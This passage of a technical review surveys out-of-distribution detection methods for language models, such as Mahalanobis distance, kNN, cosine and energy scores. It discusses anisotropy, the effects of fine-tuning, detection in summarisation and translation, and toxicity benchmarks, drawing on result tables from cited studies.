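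- **Energy** needs class logits. A language model's head instead outputs one logit for every token that could come next. In a classification task, one can use the logits of the class names or train a new head. Hofmann and colleagues consider energy unsuitable for summarisation and translation, which have no classes.
- **ViM** has the same problem, because it includes the energy. Without a head, one can still measure the residual from the mean of the features.

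### Two meanings of anisotropy

Text embeddings are often described as anisotropic. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this description to a 2018 study by Mu and Viswanath, who found that word vectors share a large common mean and a few dominant directions. These reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning.

Text researchers often measure anisotropy by the average cosine between the vectors of different texts. For a large collection, this is almost exactly the squared length of the average unit vector, so it measures how strongly the vectors share a direction. It does not measure unequal variance, which is what anisotropy has meant so far in this report. The average cosine is near 1 for a cloud that has equal variance in every direction but lies far from the origin, and near 0 for a long, thin cloud centred on the origin. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that the common measures are inaccurate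 and proposes one that does not depend on the mean.

An example shows how a common direction and a dominant coordinate distort comparisons. Suppose the familiar features have two uncorrelated coordinates. The first has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the second has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Three texts have the features P = (12, 0.5), Q = (12, −0.5) and R = (8, 0.5). Centring subtracts the mean, turning P into (2, 0.5). Whitening then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, giving (1, 1).

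| Measure | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Cosine, centred | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Cosine, whitened | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance, raw or centred | 1 | 4 |
| Euclidean distance, whitened | 2 | 2 |

The large common mean makes both raw cosines close to 1. Centring shows that P and R lie on opposite sides of that mean. The points in each pair differ by two standard deviations in one coordinate, so after whitening the distance within each pair is the same.

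Neither step changes MDS, which already subtracts means and divides by variances. A common direction should therefore matter most for cosine distance and for kNN on normalised features. Even with these scores, detection can still work when the average cosine is high. If familiar texts have a cosine of 0.9995 with their nearest neighbour and unfamiliar ones have 0.9985, the ranking is still perfect.

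### Fine-tuning helps with similar texts and hurts with different ones

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that assign a user's request to one of a fixed set of intents. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 intents in the CLINC150 dataset and tested it on requests outside those intents. MDS had an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 12.5% for the largest softmax probability. Euclidean distance did far worse than MDS.

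The fine-tuned features showed signs of neural collapse. The class means were almost perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, and the average cosine between a request and its class mean was 0.96. When Podolskiy and colleagues ordered the terms of the Mahalanobis distance by decreasing variance, unfamiliar requests differed from familiar ones mainly in the terms after the 150th. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found a similar low-variance signal in images. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

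Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared a pretrained RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned on the familiar classes. The table gives the FPR95 before and after fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

| Familiar → unfamiliar texts | kNN, pretrained | kNN, fine-tuned | MDS, pretrained | MDS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
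| IMDB → SST-2 | 21.0% | 74.1% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| NewsCategory → its held-out classes | 84.5% | 46.5% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

20 Newsgroups contains online discussion posts, and RTE contains passages for testing logical inference. IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews. Fine-tuning made it harder to detect texts from a different collection but easier to detect new classes from the same collection. This difference also explains Podolskiy and colleagues' result, since their unfamiliar requests were the same general kind as the familiar ones.

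The angles between features fit this pattern. In the pretrained model, the class means of 20 Newsgroups were 1.5 degrees apart on average, while texts lay 4.3 degrees from their own class mean, so the texts formed one tight cluster with no clear division into classes. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means were 91.0 degrees apart and texts lay 19.6 degrees from their own class mean. The frozen DINOv2 in Yang and colleagues' experiments had the same strengths and weaknesses as the pretrained RoBERTa.

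The near-perfect results may be partly due to text length and format. IMDB has full reviews, while SST-2 has single sentences. The pretrained model had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven collections that Uppaal and colleagues tested against 20 Newsgroups. The exception was IMDB, whose texts are long, like those in 20 Newsgroups.

### Does isotropy explain why cosine distance works?

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested larger models, LLaMA with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's hidden state. Their cosine score comes from earlier work on text classifiers, where it is the similarity to the closest familiar example. This gives the same ranking as kNN on normalised features with $k = 1$. They computed energy from the logits of the first token of each class name. The table gives the AUROC for two of their four familiar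 datasets: SST-2, tested against other collections, and the banking part of CLINC150, tested against held-out banking intents.

| Familiar texts | Model | MDS | Cosine | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7B, frozen | 99.1% | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| SST-2 | 7B, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 99.3% | 96.1% |
| CLINC150 banking | 7B, frozen | 89.6% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| CLINC150 banking | 65B, frozen | 95.1% | 95.6% | 82.6% |
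| CLINC150 banking | 7B, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 96.4% | 93.0% |

The energy score did badly on frozen models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' failure to produce the class names without fine-tuning. Unlike in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did not harm the distance scores on SST-2. Liu and colleagues had trained LLaMA to write the class name, and detection was worse when they added a classification head instead.

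One study concludes that cosine distance is the best detector and attributes this to the isotropy of LLaMA's features. On CLINC150, the average cosine between texts was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large.

The results support this only in part. On the frozen LLaMA models, MDS had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16 comparisons and cosine in five. Cosine's clearest advantage came when familiar examples were scarce. With one example per class, it had an AUROC of 95.4% on SST-2, while MDS had 50% because within-class covariance can't be estimated from a single example.

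The comparison with RoBERTa is also mixed. With SST-2 as the familiar data, a frozen RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 91.9% with cosine and 97.1% with MDS, as one would expect if a strong common direction harms cosine. With 20 Newsgroups, however, both scores reached 99.8%, matching cosine on LLaMA-7B, so detection was near-perfect despite RoBERTa's average cosine of 0.999. LLaMA's features are not isotropic either, since their average cosine of 0.47 means that the common direction accounts for almost half of the squared length of the normalised features. The two models also differ in size, training data and training objective.

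### Text generation without classes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adapted RMD to summarisation and translation. These tasks have no classes, so the two distances in the original RMD would be equal and the score would always be zero. The paper instead subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to a broad collection of other text, such as web pages.

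"Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models" fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on BBC news and averaged its hidden states over the input tokens. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, MDS had an AUROC of 65.1% and RMD 82.8%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated summary is under the model, had only 42.4%. On casual dialogues, which are much less like BBC news, MDS and RMD both exceeded 99%.

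RMD also helped on most translation tests, but it lowered the AUROC on legal texts from 51.1% to 38.9%. Those texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. RMD requires a second collection of text, which a simple classifier can use more directly. A logistic regression trained to separate BBC articles from web text had an AUROC of 99.7% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

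Hofmann and colleagues repeated most of these tests with kNN as well as MDS. The table shows the average AUROC over the OOD collections for features averaged over either the input tokens or the output tokens.

| Task and feature | MDS | kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, input | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| Summarisation, output | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Translation, input | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Translation, output | 71.5% | 74.4% |

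Which score works better thus depends on which hidden states one averages, even within the same model. Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 62.7% for MDS on the output features for CNN and Daily Mail articles, far below Ren and colleagues' 94.4%. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used generated ones.

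Hofmann and colleagues' method replaces the plain average with learned weighted averages, fitted only to familiar texts. With the input features, its FPR95 on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for MDS. The method also learns which directions to compare, so better pooling may not explain the whole improvement.

### Recent comparisons

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested how well three of the scores, computed on 768-dimensional sentence embeddings, detect questions that a chatbot's knowledge base cannot answer. The embedding model has no classifier head, so they trained a two-class logistic regression to supply logits for ViM. The table gives the accuracy.

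| Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | MDS | kNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | other subjects | 99.0% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Substance use | other subjects | 80.0% | 97.6% | 80.8% |
| COVID-19 vaccines | written by GPT-4o | 94.4% | 74.3% | 93.7% |
| Substance use | written by GPT-4o | 66.2% | 77.1% | 70.8% |

MDS did better than kNN on the vaccine questions but worse on the substance-use questions. The substance-use collection has 629 question–answer pairs, fewer than the number of feature dimensions. If the Gaussian was fitted to no more questions than that, its covariance lacked full rank, which may be why MDS did badly there.

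Results are worse when toxic text is treated as out-of-distribution. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied energy, kNN and Mahalanobis scores to text embeddings. On toxicity benchmarks, kNN had an AUROC of about 80% to 84%, but its FPR95 was typically above 80%.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found that distance can rank toxic texts as more familiar than ordinary ones. Saghir used nine numbers to summarise how the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, change from layer to layer, then scored each text by the Mahalanobis distance between its summary and the average for non-toxic texts. On a hate-speech collection, this score had an AUROC of 44.4%, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% using the same nine numbers.

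The reason is that a group's average squared distance from the reference equals the squared distance of its centre plus the group's spread. Suppose the familiar texts have a squared centre distance of 0 and a spread of 9, and the toxic texts have 1 and 7. The average toxic text then scores 8 and the average familiar text 9, even though the toxic centre is farther away. Saghir tested this by expanding the toxic group around its centre until both groups had the same spread, which raised the AUROC from 44.4% to 54.5%. On spam, where the unfamiliar group was more spread out, equalising the spreads lowered the AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%.

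Saghir also showed that text length can inflate results. A different score, based on how hidden states spread and drift, had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam, but only 53.0% when the spam and ordinary messages had similar lengths. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose only slightly, from 82.8% to 84.8%. Ten earlier tests showed no clearly backward rankings, with five results clearly above chance and five inconclusive.

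### Where researchers measured anisotropy and where they assumed it

Many recent papers cite anisotropy without measuring it on their own features. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) builds a score on the assumption that familiar inputs occupy a narrow cone. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) whitens features from every layer of a code model so that common code structure does not dominate the cosine. Both rely on earlier work for evidence of anisotropy.

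*Kronecker Embeddings* measures anisotropy in six recent models. GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much as the next most anisotropic model. But the measurements are of token embeddings and were not compared with OOD detection. Anisotropy is also not always harmful, since *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making features less isotropic tended to improve fine-tuned models on their ordinary tasks.

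There is also little evidence on how detection varies by layer. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) compared layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on clean text and on text with typing errors in 80% of the words. The layers largely agreed on which texts were unfamiliar, and neighbouring layers agreed most. However, the paper computes its "energy" from internal activations, so it is not the logit-based energy score.

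EigenTrack, a method in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), uses the spectrum itself for detection. It follows the eigenvalues of a model's hidden activations as the model generates text and feeds summaries of them to a trained recurrent classifier. This spectrum describes a single response, whereas the spectrum that matters for MDS describes a whole collection of familiar texts. None of these studies compares the spectra of many language models with their detection errors, as Janiak and colleagues did for vision networks.
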